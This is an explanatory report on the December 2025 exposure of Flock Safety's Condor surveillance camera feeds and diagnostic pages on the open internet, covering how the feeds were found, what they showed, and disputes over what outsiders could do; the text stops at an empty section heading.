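# The exposure of Flock Safety's Condor camera feeds on the open internet

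## What Condor cameras are and how a camera can become public

In December 2025, at least 60 surveillance cameras from the American company Flock Safety were streaming live video to the open internet, where anyone could watch without a username or password. They were Condor cameras, which can turn, zoom in and follow people automatically. Benn Jordan, a technologist with a YouTube channel, discovered the streams and shared them with the security researcher Jon Gaines and the news site 404 Media. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* described public access to live feeds, control panels and 30 days of downloadable recordings. The site's reporter confirmed the finding by walking in front of cameras in Bakersfield, California, while watching himself on his phone. Flock acknowledged the problem, attributed it to a configuration error and said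 the number of affected devices was very small.

The main dates are these:

- November or December 2025: Jordan finds the feeds. The exact day is unpublished. Koebler (2026), in *How Benn Jordan Discovered Flock's Cameras Were Left Streaming to the Internet*, recalls only that Jordan contacted him soon after releasing an earlier video about Flock's license plate readers, which came out in November.
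- 22 December 2025: 404 Media publishes its article, a date recorded in OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents. Jordan releases his own video the same Monday.
- 23 December 2025: Flock posts a public statement, Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025). By then it has notified the affected customers directly.
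- 24 December 2025: Nieland (2025), in *Vendor error ‘exposed’ some Cedar Rapids police cameras*, reports that police in that Iowa city have heard from Flock about at least one downtown camera.
- January 2026: The story spreads to local and specialist outlets, among them SFist (2026) on 6 January and Schneier on Security's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (2026). Koebler's podcast interview with Jordan follows on 12 January.
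- 27 March 2026: Flock's chief information security officer, Castaldo (2026), in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, gives a fuller company account.

Castaldo places Jordan's video in January 2026. That must be a slip, since Nieland was already describing it on Christmas Eve.

### Flock Safety and its license plate readers

Garrett Langley, an electrical engineer in Atlanta, founded Flock in 2017 with two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd, after a string of break-ins. Its first customers were homeowners' associations, which still made up more than 40% of the business four years later, according to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026). Police contracts are now a larger share. Gioino reported that by August 2026 the company had cameras in more than 5,000 communities across 49 states and annual recurring revenue above $500 million. GHSA's undated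 profile, *Flock Safety*, gives a different count of customers, with more than 6,000 communities, 5,000 law enforcement agencies and 1,000 businesses.

Flock had around 1,600 employees before a round of voluntary departures in October 2026, according to Primack's *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (2026). The company announced layoffs on 2 December, and ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) cited a notice to Georgia labor officials that listed cuts to 391 of 1,409 jobs. Primack linked the company's troubles to a series of controversies, including police misuse of plate readers. Neither report mentions the exposed cameras, so they provide no basis for treating the Condor episode as a cause of the layoffs.

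Flock's main product is the license plate reader, a camera that photographs passing vehicles and turns their plates into searchable text. It takes roughly six to twelve still images of each vehicle, according to a ZDNET passage that beSpacific reproduces. Software also identifies the make, model, color, visible damage and details such as bumper stickers, so an officer without a plate number can search by description. Langley, defending the technology to a Los Angeles television station in 2026, called the result "a static picture of a car".

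Flock often has license plate readers in mind when it explains its cameras to the public. In *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (2026), Flock Safety defines a Flock camera as a license plate reader and writes that its cameras "focus on vehicles, not people". That is a reasonable description of what plate readers are for, but it does not describe Condor, which films whoever is in front of it. Flock confirmed to Gioino that more than half of its new revenue now comes from products other than plate readers, including video, gunshot detection, drones and search software.

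### What Condor does

Flock launched Condor in May 2023 as a subscription for live and recorded video. Flock Safety's *More Products. More Possibilities* (2023) announced two models. One was a pan-tilt-zoom (PTZ) camera, which can turn sideways, tilt up and down, and zoom in. The other was a fixed "bullet" camera with a narrower view and a longer range. The exposed cameras that 404 Media counted were PTZ models. The subscription included 30 days of recordings, so an outsider who reached an exposed camera found about a month of video.

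A plate reader captures a car only as it passes, but a Condor camera keeps recording, so it can show who got out of the car, where they walked and what they did there. 404 Media described Condor as built to record and track people rather than vehicles, while Flock's own material covers both people and vehicles.

Police departments and private businesses buy Condor cameras. Flock Safety's *Stop Choosing Between Coverage and Clarity* (2025) markets a newer version to retailers, freight companies and apartment complexes as well as to police. It records from one lens fixed on the wide scene and another that zooms, so an operator who zooms in on one person doesn't lose sight of everything else, as happens with a single lens. Customers can mount the camera on a wall, a pole or an existing structure, power it from the mains or a solar panel, and connect it over the mobile network without a local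 internet line. When the solar model appeared, Government Technology (2024) quoted the company as saying it could "be placed anywhere".

Because of that flexibility, Condor cameras are used in places where people spend time on foot. Flock Safety's *Video Cameras* recommends the PTZ models for parking lots, intersections and parks. PTZ cameras are still a small part of some cities' systems. Cedar Rapids Police Department's *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) listed 70 fixed plate readers, two plate readers mounted on patrol cars, and five downtown PTZ cameras that the department had not finished installing.

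Flock introduced Condor's automatic zoom, called Guardian Mode, in *New AI Video Analytics Features* (2024). The software finds people and vehicles, zooms in on them and records detailed video around the clock without an operator. In Flock's demonstration, the camera zooms in on a suspect who leaves his car, steals something from another and returns. A separate feature sends an email, text message or app notification when a person enters a restricted area after hours.

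Whether this counts as tracking depends on the meaning of the word. Under the heading "Follow Movements Automatically", Flock says the system captures "fixed points in time, not continuous tracking". The heading and the caveat seem to conflict, though Flock may mean that Guardian Mode produces a series of close-ups rather than a continuous trail of one person's movements through a city. Within a single camera's view, 404 Media watched a Condor camera zoom in on a man on rollerblades and keep him in view as he went by, which can fairly be called following. Flock's published material suggests that following a person from one camera to the next is left to a human operator.

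SFist wrote that Condor cameras "can even do facial recognition", but 404 Media's report does not support this. It describes cameras zooming in on faces, which produces a clear picture of a face but does not match it to a name. Flock denies using facial recognition, although the denial appears on a page about plate readers.

Police can also steer the cameras themselves. In Police1's *Flock Safety reveals expanded product suite*, a sponsored press release, Lt. Wesley Herman of the Citrus Heights police in California described an operator zooming in during traffic stops and passing information to the officer on the street. Officers had begun timing their stops to happen near the cameras for added safety.

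The operator uses FlockOS, the company's software for police and private security teams. Flock Safety's *FlockOS* advertises a single map that combines video, plate readers, drones, gunshot sensors and 911 calls, and runs on anything from a command center to a laptop. An officer who gets a plate reader alert can therefore go straight to live video from a nearby Condor camera.

Flock demonstrated the combination to police in a 2023 webinar, *Introducing Condor Live and Recorded Video*. The speakers were Sgt. Seth Cimino of Citrus Heights and Kevin Cox, a former sergeant from Grand Prairie, Texas. According to 404 Media, Cox opened a screen showing several cameras, turned and zoomed them in real time, and moved from one to another. He told the audience that a camera could make out people, their clothing and cars up to half a mile away. He also said the system helps prosecutors because the plate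 reader places a vehicle at the scene and the video shows a judge what happened there. Cox was a consultant to Flock and Cimino later joined the company, so the half-mile figure is best read as a sales claim. The account of how officers use the system is more credible because Herman described much the same practice.

### How a camera on a pole becomes reachable

A camera on a pole usually sends its video over the mobile phone network instead of through a cable to a police station. It compresses the video and transmits it through a built-in modem, and the carrier passes it on to Flock's cloud servers. Officers watch by signing in to FlockOS, so they normally connect to those servers and not directly to the camera.

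A Condor camera is a small computer with a network address, and it can answer requests as well as send video. Each exposed camera served its own diagnostic web page, which 404 Media called an administrator control panel and Flock calls a debug interface. Castaldo describes it as a tool for field technicians who are nearby, setting up or troubleshooting the camera.

Two separate barriers can keep a stranger away from a page like that. One is a private cellular network, a closed part of a mobile carrier's network reserved for one customer's devices. Cameras on it can send video to the company's servers, but computers on the public internet can't reach them. Castaldo writes that Flock's devices normally connect this way, and that a carrier moved a small number of PTZ cameras onto the public network that phones use.

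Outsiders can reach a device over the internet when it has an address that accepts incoming requests and is running a program that responds to them. A phone can be online without meeting the first condition. Carriers commonly place phones behind shared addresses, which let a phone start a connection to a website but prevent an outsider from starting one to the phone. The exposed cameras evidently met both conditions, because the diagnostic page loaded for people unaffiliated with Flock.

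The other barrier is a login, which limits who can use the page even when anyone can reach it. The exposed cameras had no login, so once the private network no longer kept strangers from reaching the page, nothing kept them from using it. A login would have kept casual visitors from the video, though weak passwords and software flaws can let people get past one. Castaldo reports that Flock has since changed the diagnostic page to require a login.

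A device search engine will soon find a device that lacks both protections. It contacts huge numbers of internet addresses in turn, records which ones answer and what kind of device seems to be replying, and puts the results in a searchable catalog. It does this without needing a link or a tip from an insider. An ordinary search engine such as Google mostly finds pages by following links from other pages, and nobody would have linked to a camera's diagnostic page. Jordan told 404 Media that he and Gaines found many of the cameras with Shodan, a device search engine that researchers regularly use to find badly secured equipment.

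Castaldo gives a similar explanation but stresses that a person had to know what to search for. This is true, and it reduces the number of likely visitors. But it is a weak safeguard, because one person can easily tell another what to search for, and the scanning continues whether or not anyone is looking for Flock cameras.

### Exposure and hacking

Hacking a system means getting past something meant to keep people out, for instance by stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw. An exposed device has no such barrier to the public. The usual cause is an incorrect setting, and the software may be working as designed. Jordan's description of the Condor feeds is consistent with exposure, because he and Gaines found the links and saw the video at once, without a username or password.

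News coverage has not always distinguished a data breach from a misconfiguration. WPTV, a Florida television station, headlined its report *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*, while Flock calls the incident a "limited configuration issue". For the Condor cameras, Flock's term describes the mechanism more accurately, since viewers had no password to break, but it leaves open how serious the result was. People filmed in a park were no better protected than if someone had broken a password to watch them.

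Castaldo also writes that the error gave nobody access to Flock's cloud. Even if that is correct, visitors could still get both live and archived footage from the camera's own diagnostic page without using the cloud.

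## What the reporters and researchers saw

### How Jordan found the feeds

Jordan had already made two videos about Flock and was not looking for another story about the company. He told Koebler, the 404 Media reporter who wrote the December article, that he had plenty of other things to do. One night, while putting off sleep, he was browsing Shodan and noticed results that resembled Flock equipment from his earlier research. He had often skipped results like these, partly because opening a page on an unknown device can reveal the visitor's internet address. This time he opened them and found the cameras' diagnostic pages, with live video and about a month of recordings.

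Jordan estimates he found about 40 cameras. He confirmed that at least ten were active and then stopped counting. He passed some of the details to Gaines, who had recently found vulnerabilities in several of Flock's license plate readers. Gaines searched more skillfully and found more. Jordan also contacted Koebler and suggested working on the story together.

In his December video, Jordan says that nobody needed to be an expert to find the cameras and get in. Getting in was easy, but finding the cameras was probably a little harder than he suggests. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* describes Jordan as a musician with no formal background in cybersecurity, but he had spent months studying Flock's devices and recognized them when they came up.

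The diagnostic pages did not always make clear where a camera was or who owned it. Koebler worked out which towns a few of the cameras were in. Two were in Bakersfield, about two hours' drive from his home.

### The tests in Bakersfield and Brookhaven

Koebler and Jordan went to the cameras and checked whether they themselves appeared on the screen. This ruled out the possibility that the footage was an old recording, a sales demonstration or a decoy set up by a security team to attract intruders.

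The first Bakersfield camera was above a traffic signal outside a business park. 404 Media reported that Koebler walked into the intersection, looked up, waved, and saw himself clearly on his phone. His colleagues watched him on the same feed from hundreds of miles away.

The second camera was on a traffic signal beside a shopping mall. Koebler walked his dog in front of it and filmed the camera while it filmed him. Both Bakersfield cameras gave wide shots from fairly far back. Koebler told Jordan afterward that seeing himself had affected him more than he expected, even though he had driven there for that purpose.

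These tests show that the two feeds were live, because Koebler's movements appeared on his phone as he made them. They also tie each feed to a physical camera on a public street. His colleagues' part in the tests shows that a viewer did not have to be near the camera or use Koebler's phone. By contrast, Engadget notes that the attacks on plate readers that Jordan and Gaines showed in November required someone to reach the device and press a button on it.

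Jordan ran his own test on the Peachtree Creek Greenway, a bike path in the Atlanta suburb of Brookhaven. He stood in front of a Condor camera with the feed open on his phone and read out Flock's response to his earlier findings. When people on the path asked what he was doing, he showed them their own picture on the phone. He told Koebler they were astonished. The cameras there were closer to the path than the ones in Bakersfield, and Jordan could hear them turning as they followed him.

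He then went home, downloaded the camera's recording of his speech and put it in his video. TheTVDB's *This Flock Camera Leak is like Netflix For Stalkers* (2025), a catalog entry for the 12-minute video, describes it as "filmed on a publicly deployed Flock Safety camera". Unlike Koebler's tests, the download showed that the archive was real and that an outsider could copy it, which a live feed alone would not have shown.

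Jordan treats the scene as a refutation of Flock's claim that it has never been hacked, but it better refutes the idea that outsiders could not get the video. DeleteMe's *This Week on What the Hack*, a podcast episode with extracts from Jordan's video, includes part of the Flock statement he read. Flock argues that someone who obtained a device leased to a city still could not reach the footage, because the device stores it only very briefly. That statement responded to his research on plate readers and may be accurate for them, but a visitor could reach a month of video on the Condor camera in front of him without touching the device.

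The tests cover only a few cameras, two in Bakersfield and several in Brookhaven, and do not show how many others were open, when the exposure began or who else was watching. But they make it much easier to believe what Jordan, Gaines and 404 Media reported about the feeds they only watched remotely, since those feeds came through the same kind of page. Flock also confirmed in its notice to the Cedar Rapids police that outsiders could view live and recorded video without an account.

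### What the footage showed

404 Media found cameras at a parking lot belonging to New York City's transportation department, on a corner in a New Orleans suburb and in several cul-de-sacs. Others pointed at a skate park, a pool, a church, an apartment complex, a parking garage and a Lowe's parking lot. Koebler also remembered seeing a soccer field and what looked like a Christmas fair. Jordan told him they probably saw more footage without cars than with them.

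A camera at one playground filmed children on a swing set, some of whom seemed to be without an adult. That feed disturbed Jordan the most, and he wanted to make it public so people would understand the danger. Koebler was relieved that few people came to the playground while he was watching. The same camera, or one like it, recorded a man of about 30 who walked to the swings alone, looked around, played on them for fifteen minutes and left. Jordan doubted the man would have enjoyed himself if he had known someone could see him.

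Many scenes would have been visible to anyone passing by. Shoppers loaded Christmas presents into their cars, and drivers waited at a stoplight. In Bakersfield a camera followed a man across a Macy's parking lot, and near Atlanta another zoomed in on a woman walking her dog. *Flock Exposed* (2025), from the police trade site Law Officer, mentions families loading groceries at Lowe's. In *Dozens of Flock AI camera feeds were just out there*, Roth quotes Jordan describing a man leaving his house in New York in the morning and a couple arguing at a street market in Atlanta.

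The Iowa feed was more sensitive. *Metro security camera breach included Cedar Rapids* (Hunter, 2025) relays a local television report that Jordan watched police and medics respond to a mental health check downtown. He was at home in Atlanta at the time. A passerby might have seen the same thing, but only by being on that street at that moment.

404 Media watched one camera follow the man on rollerblades along the Brookhaven path. Minutes later, he appeared on another exposed camera farther along. When he stopped underneath one of the cameras, the picture was sharp enough to show that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone. Jordan told DeleteMe that he could read the text on the screen.

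The people watching seem to have recognized him themselves when he appeared on the second camera. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the cameras automatically tracked him from one to the other. The viewers could see him again because several cameras along the same path were open. A stranger with those links could have followed someone for some distance without special software, as long as the person stayed on the path.

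Jordan attributes the zooming to AI, and this is most likely right. On several feeds, 404 Media saw cameras zoom in repeatedly on people who were doing nothing unusual, which matches Flock's description of its automatic mode. Officers in several towns are unlikely to have spent their time zooming in on people walking dogs. The video alone cannot prove that AI was responsible, because an officer can also steer a Condor camera by hand and the result might look much the same.

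Koebler also showed some of the clips to Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Quintin told 404 Media that the clips showed Flock's ambition to watch everyone all the time. The clips show that the cameras singled out people who were under no apparent suspicion, but they cannot establish the company's aims.

### What a month of recordings adds

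The archive let outsiders learn people's habits. When Jordan showed the feeds to WPTV, he gave the example of a woman who walked alone on a forest trail at 7 p.m. Someone watching live might see her only once, but with a month of recordings they could check whether she came every evening and whether anyone was ever with her.

Jordan says he also identified specific people from the footage. He later told The Jordan Harbinger Show that a month of video from a trail, a parking lot and a playground had let him build profiles of strangers detailed enough for a burglar to know when they were home. He left most of what he learned out of his video because he thought sharing it would be unethical, so viewers can't check the identifications and have to rely on his account. His claim about routines is easier to accept, because anyone with a month of video from one place can see who comes back.

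404 Media reported that every camera it found had recordings going back 30 days, while Jordan usually says 31, perhaps because he counts the current day. In his recording at the Bakersfield mall, Koebler said he believed the control panel saved about eighteen minutes at a time. He does not explain this, but it would fit with the longer figure if the camera divided its recordings into short files. The published article and Jordan's use of the archive better support a figure of about a month.

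### How many cameras were open

Published counts of the exposed cameras range from about 40 to at least 70. Some come from the people who searched, and others from outlets retelling the story. *Videos*, the campaign site StopFlockSafety's guide to films about Flock, gives the most exact number, 67, but gives no source for it.

| Source | Number | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan, interviewed by Koebler | About 40 | His own search, with at least 10 confirmed as active |
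| Koebler, recorded in Bakersfield | Between 40 and 60 | Live streams known to him at that point |
| 404 Media | At least 60 | Condor cameras with open streams and control panels |
| Roth | More than 60 | Live feeds, based on Jordan and 404 Media |
| StopFlockSafety | At least 67 | Condor streams, in a summary of Jordan's video |
| Jordan's video, as heard on DeleteMe | Nearly 70 | Control pages, after Gaines joined the search |
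| Law Officer | Nearly 70 | Devices, "many of which" were Condors |
| Hunter | Up to 70 | Cameras other than those in Cedar Rapids |
| Engadget | At least 70 | Cameras, many of them Condors |

The counts differ mostly because they reflect different stages of the search. Jordan's 40 was a rough estimate of what he found alone, and the total rose once Gaines joined in. Koebler's "between forty and sixty" comes from a recording he made before the article, when the search may still have been under way. By publication, 404 Media was confident of at least 60.

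The difference between 60 and nearly 70 is harder to explain. In his video, Jordan counts administration pages, and some of those may have loaded without a working stream. His first search suggests this, since he had confirmed only ten of his roughly 40 finds as active when he stopped checking. A device search engine can also list a camera twice if the camera's internet address changes between scans. It can also miss a camera that was offline during the scan, so the true total could be higher than any of these figures.

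The number also changed as other outlets repeated it. In Hunter's article, "nearly 70" became "up to 70" cameras in addition to those in Cedar Rapids, and in Engadget's it became "at least 70". Neither article mentions a new search that would justify the increase.

Law Officer and Engadget both describe the devices in a way that could include cameras other than Condors, but that may just be loose wording. 404 Media's figure refers specifically to Condor cameras, and Flock told WPTV that only Condors were affected. "At least 60 Condor cameras" is therefore the safest description, though it is an incomplete count based on what three people found.

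The number of exposed cameras is uncertain even within a single city. Police in Cedar Rapids confirmed that at least one downtown camera was affected, according to Nieland. Hunter reports that the police learned of the issue with their "five Condor model cameras", which could mean that all five were open or only that the city has five. Flock did not answer 404 Media's question about how many devices the error affected. For comparison, Brookhaven alone had a contract that included 64 Condor cameras, though the exposed cameras were spread across several states.

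It is possible to estimate how much video was within reach at any one time. If 60 cameras each held 30 days of continuous recording, the total would be:

60 cameras × 30 days × 24 hours = 43,200 camera-hours

That is almost five years of video. It is an upper bound for 60 cameras, because it assumes that they all recorded day and night and kept a full 30 days of footage. If only the ten cameras that Jordan first confirmed had been open, the same calculation would give 7,200 hours. Much of the footage would have shown empty playgrounds and parking lots at night, and nobody has suggested that Jordan or anyone else downloaded all of it.

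The cameras kept recording during the exposure, so each further day added as much as 1,440 hours of footage across 60 cameras. Someone who came back regularly for two weeks could have accessed as much as 63,360 hours in all, including footage the cameras had since deleted to make room.

### How long the exposure lasted

404 Media wrote in December that the misconfiguration had lasted at least days. Koebler said in the January interview that it had lasted "at least days, maybe weeks". The estimate of at least days is well supported because Jordan had watched the Brookhaven cameras online days before he visited them.

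"Weeks" is probably also accurate for at least some of the cameras. StopFlockSafety dates Jordan's previous Flock video to 18 November. He told Koebler that he then avoided the subject of Flock with Gaines for a few weeks, until he found the feeds. In the video of 22 December, he says that he found them "a few weeks ago". If both descriptions are roughly right, he found them around the beginning of December. He also says in the December video that some of the cameras were still open. Although he may have recorded that line several days before the video came out, it suggests that some cameras remained public for about two weeks after he found them.

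That line conflicts with Flock's statement, in a 404 Media article published the same day, that it had already fixed the problem. The simplest explanation is that Flock closed the remaining feeds after Jordan finished recording. It is also possible that the company closed some feeds before others.

None of this, including the month of recordings, shows when the exposure began. A camera saves video whether or not strangers can reach it, so a visitor could have seen the previous 30 days of video even if the camera had been public for only an hour. Two days after the story broke, Nieland reported that it was unclear how long the vulnerability had been in place.

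### Whether anyone else was watching

Jordan found two signs that he was not the first visitor. One was in a camera's logs, which showed video player errors from 45 minutes before he opened the page, when he had not yet told Gaines about the cameras. He took this to mean that somebody had tried to play the video and had trouble with it, because he thought the player would not have started by itself.

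Jordan admits that he can't prove someone viewed the feed before him, and the errors in the log could have innocent explanations. A Flock technician may have been checking the camera, which was the purpose of the diagnostic page. Jordan thought it unlikely that Flock would sit and watch a playground, but a technician could have opened the video briefly during a repair. An automatic test could perhaps also have caused the errors. If the camera's clock was 45 minutes slow, they might have come from Jordan's own visit. The log entries give reason to suspect an earlier viewer but don't show who it was.

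The other sign was an email Jordan received after he had told his collaborators about the feeds. The sender reported finding a similar camera through a web search engine. This is better evidence because the sender described finding a camera independently. But Jordan has not published the message, and a "similar" camera may not have been one of the same group. The email also came after his discovery, so it does not show that anyone found the feeds before him.

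Koebler and Jordan both argue that other people probably found the cameras, because many researchers and criminals use Shodan. That seems reasonable, especially if the feeds were open for weeks. Anyone inclined to misuse them would have had little reason to tell others. Still, a camera can be listed on Shodan without anyone opening its page, and neither the log nor the email shows that anyone used the footage to follow or harm a person.

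Jordan did not investigate the logs much further. He told Koebler that computer crime laws limited him to opening what the search engine had listed, and that examining the system more closely might have revealed a lot more. A record of which internet addresses had visited each camera, and when, would be far more useful than errors from a video player. It could distinguish Flock's technicians from strangers, and it might show how long strangers had been able to get in.

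## Whether outsiders could control the cameras

Flock Safety and the people who found the feeds agree that strangers could watch live and recorded video through the diagnostic page, but disagree about what else strangers could do there. In December, Flock wrote that the page "does not allow camera control". Other accounts claimed that strangers could control or manipulate the cameras, and some added that strangers could delete police footage.

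The word "control" causes some of the confusion, because it can mean anything from changing a setting to turning the lens. The evidence is strong for some of these powers and missing for others:

| Power | Who reports it | Flock's position | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching live | 404 Media, Jordan | Agrees | Demonstrated |
| Downloading the archive | 404 Media, Jordan | Agrees that strangers could view recordings | Demonstrated |
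| Reading logs | 404 Media, Jordan | Wrote that only video was visible | Consistent first-hand accounts |
| Running diagnostics | 404 Media | Calls the page a diagnostic tool | Plausible, no known test |
| Changing settings | 404 Media | No specific answer | Probable, no known test |
| Deleting video | Jordan, WPTV | Denies it | Asserted, no known test |
| Steering the lens | Secondary accounts | Denies it | No known first-hand claim |

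### Downloading footage and reading logs

The tests in Bakersfield and Brookhaven confirmed that outsiders could watch live video. Jordan's Brookhaven download shows that visitors could also save copies of recorded video, which Flock describes in its statements as "visible" without mentioning saving. In a clip on DeleteMe's podcast, Jordan compares the page to Netflix and says a visitor could click through a month of footage without typing anything.

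PetaPixel's retelling, *Big Brother Left the Door Open* (2025), describes the archive as 30 days of footage in one passage and "months of archived footage" in another. Nothing in the original reporting supports the longer period.

404 Media also reported that the page displayed a running text log of what the camera was doing. Jordan described video player errors in the log that made him suspect an earlier visitor. In his Bakersfield recording, Koebler said that visitors could "sometimes" see logs and the type of camera, so the pages may have differed.

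These accounts conflict with Flock's December claim that live or recorded video was "the only content visible". Flock may have meant footage by "content". Taken literally, the claim is hard to believe even if Flock described the page accurately, because a technician troubleshooting a camera needs to see more than its picture.

In the January interview, Koebler said a visitor could "change some of the logs if you wanted to", but the December article mentioned only seeing them. He may have misspoken and meant settings, which the article did say a visitor could change. If he was right about the logs, a visitor could have erased traces of their visit, so the remaining entries would be less reliable evidence of who had been there.

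The article also said that visitors could run diagnostics. That is plausible given the page's purpose, but the published accounts do not explain what the diagnostics did, so it is unclear whether a stranger could have used them to disrupt a camera. On devices like these, some tests only report the equipment's condition, while others interrupt its operation, for example by restarting it.

### Changing settings

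404 Media reported in its opening paragraphs that anyone could "change settings". Later in the article, it said only that a visitor could change some settings, and it did not name any. The reporters changed none themselves, so they were presumably relying on the options they saw on the page.

That is a reasonable basis, because without a login the page had no obvious way to distinguish a technician from a stranger, and an option that worked for one should have worked for the other. Some options may still have been inactive or needed a further step that the reporters never reached.

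Flock has not directly said whether visitors could change camera settings. Its denial of "camera control" could cover settings or only moving the lens. In a March 2026 post, Castaldo denied that visitors could control the camera or delete or modify recorded video, but did not mention settings. The post gives 404 Media some support, because it describes the page as a tool technicians use to "set up and troubleshoot" cameras. Flock's December statement had called it "troubleshooting-only". Setting up a camera normally involves choosing settings, so visitors could probably change at least a few.

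How much this matters depends on which settings they were. Renaming a camera would do little harm. But on many PTZ cameras, the settings include the direction the lens returns to when idle, the areas it must not film and whether it follows people automatically. Changing those could affect what the camera recorded without anyone steering it.

Commenters on the Slashdot post *What Happened After Security Researchers Found 60 Flock Cameras Livestreaming* raised the possibility that outsiders could control the cameras. One imagined a stranger leaving a camera pointed at a wall or the sky. Another worried about cameras that avoid private areas only because they are programmed to. These are sensible concerns about PTZ cameras in general, but the commenters offered no evidence that the Condor page included the settings an outsider would need to make such changes.

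### Deleting video

The claim that outsiders could delete footage comes from Jordan. In the December video, which Slashdot quotes, he says he could have deleted any of the footage by pressing a button and could see where the camera stored its video files. In January he told Koebler that he had been able to delete the 31 days of recordings.

Jordan did not try to control the cameras. "Making any modification to the cameras is illegal, so I didn't do this," he says in the video. His claim rests on two things he saw on the page, one of which is stronger evidence than the other.

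The file locations are weak evidence that outsiders could delete recordings, because a computer can let someone view and copy a file without letting them remove it. The delete button is stronger evidence, because designers normally include one only if it works, and the page didn't require a password. But the camera could still have rejected the command, or the button could have removed a recording from the list on the page without deleting the file.

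404 Media's list of what visitors could do does not include deletion, although its reporter was working with Jordan and had access to the same kind of page. The site may have left deletion out because it could not confirm it. Koebler did not challenge Jordan when Jordan mentioned deletion in the interview, but he did not say he had seen the delete button himself.

Flock's December statement does not mention deletion. WPTV reports that Chris Colwell, the company's senior vice president for customer experience, told police departments by email that Jordan's claims were inaccurate, but it does not specify which claims he meant. Castaldo's post in March does contain a specific denial. As Flock's chief information security officer, he can find out what the page could do. But the post includes no screenshot, list of functions or test result, and Flock has an obvious interest in the answer.

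Both sides could be partly right. Jordan was describing files on the camera, and Flock Safety advertises cloud access to its video cameras' footage. If Flock's servers already held a copy of a recording, deleting the camera's copy would not have destroyed the recording. That would fit a loose reading of Castaldo's denial, but it appears in a passage about the diagnostic page, and most readers would take the denial to include recordings on the camera.

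The difference matters for criminal cases. One Slashdot commenter argued that any competent defense lawyer could use the exposure to create reasonable doubt about Flock evidence, but the publicly known facts don't support so broad a claim. Missing footage might raise questions if a stranger could have deleted the only copy, but the ability to delete a recording does not make the remaining recordings false. Other commenters also discussed altering or replacing video, but Jordan does not claim that this was possible in the passages Slashdot quotes.

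News reports made the claim about deletion look better established than it was. Roth listed it with the powers that 404 Media had described and credited the whole list to 404 Media and Jordan together, so a reader could easily conclude that both had confirmed the claim.

WPTV stated as fact that people could "even delete video from the system" and said the exposure let outsiders "view and manipulate" police feeds. It did not describe a test or name a source for the deletion claim. Jordan was probably the source, since the station interviewed him and he showed it the feeds.

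The claim then began to look more like an admission by Flock. A sentence in The Auto Wire's *Flock Safety Exposese Live Police Camera Feeds in Data Breach* starts with what the company said about the number of cameras and ends by saying outsiders could delete video. Flock had confirmed the exposure, but not that outsiders could delete video.

### Steering and automatic tracking

On several feeds, 404 Media watched cameras zoom in on passers-by and follow them. The reporters sent the cameras no commands, so these movements do not show that a person on the internet could steer a camera.

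Guardian Mode most likely moved the lens. Flock Safety's *AI Features for Flock Video* advertises this automatic zoom as working even "when no physical camera operator is present". Whether the software or an officer moved the lens, strangers watching the feed would not have affected it.

Jordan's film from the Brookhaven path is especially easy to misread as showing him control the cameras, because he had a feed open on his phone in a place where they turned to follow people. He told DeleteMe that Condors follow anyone who walks past, and did not say he was directing them from his phone.

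To demonstrate steering, a visitor would have to choose a direction and make the camera turn that way with nobody there for the software to follow. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and neither 404 Media's article nor Jordan's interviews include a claim that visitors could steer the cameras from the page. Flock is therefore mostly denying something about steering that the people who found the feeds did not allege.

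The denial may still be accurate. Gaines told DeleteMe that Condors are "pretty dumb cameras" that rely on separate computer boxes. If the diagnostic page ran on one of those boxes, it could have given access to recordings and logs without including motor controls. This is a guess about the design, and even if it is right, the page could still have let outsiders steer the cameras.

Nieland reported that Flock, in its notice to the Cedar Rapids police, said outsiders could not reach its cloud, customer accounts or search tools. Nieland's article does not mention camera control, which Flock addressed in its public statement of 23 December. The newspaper may have left it out, so this is weak evidence that Flock's position changed.

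A hurried reader could combine two separate statements in the coverage and conclude that strangers could steer the cameras. 404 Media called the page an "administrator control panel" and also wrote that Condor cameras "can be controlled by AI or manually". The first phrase refers to a page of settings and the second to how the product normally works. PetaPixel likewise describes manual steering as a feature of Condor and, separately, reports that strangers could reach "administrative controls".

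The AI-generated summary in the OECD entry says the exposure let anyone "control the cameras". A second AI-generated passage, about Roth's article, describes "unauthorized viewing and control" as having happened, but Roth did not report that anyone had taken control of a camera. The OECD warns that the material in its register does not represent its official views.

Koebler and Jordan complained about this kind of drift in January. They were glad people were spreading their work on TikTok and Instagram, but said some retellings got details wrong and reached far more people than the originals. Jordan added that people sometimes asked him to defend claims he had never made.

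### Why nobody has settled the dispute

Jordan and 404 Media had good reasons not to press the buttons. Changing a police camera without permission could have been a crime, and deleting footage could have damaged a real investigation. They can show what they watched and downloaded, but because they didn't test the buttons, they can't prove what else would have worked.

Flock then closed the pages to the public and later reported adding a login, so outsiders can no longer check without the company's permission. Jordan had sought permission for wider research before he filmed in Brookhaven. He says in the December video that he publicly offered to pay for a security study of Flock's deployed equipment and let the company supervise it, but received no response. The offer followed his work on plate readers, but such a study could have covered Condor too.

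Neither side appears to have issued a correction. Flock's December statement now shows the date 24 July 2026 above its original publication date and still contains the denial that outsiders could control the cameras. Koebler repeated in January that visitors could see the settings, and Jordan repeated his claim about deletion.

Flock's critics have not produced a test either. In *Trust Me, Bro*, van Pelt's long and hostile review of Castaldo's post objects to the missing password and the lack of evidence for the company's security claims, but it does not address Castaldo's sentence about control and deletion.

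Flock could resolve most of this by publishing a list of the page's functions in December 2025. An independent tester could check the list by running the old software on a spare camera, without risking police footage. The tester would need to check both the camera and Flock's cloud to find out whether a stranger could have deleted every copy of a recording or only one.

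## How Flock explained the exposure

Flock has given two explanations for the exposure. In December 2025 it told customers that the affected cameras were part of a testing process with mobile carriers. In March 2026 its security chief wrote that a carrier had moved them onto the wrong network. Both may be true, but Flock has not explained how they are related, and it has not published the number of cameras, the dates or the carrier's name.

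### The statements of December and January

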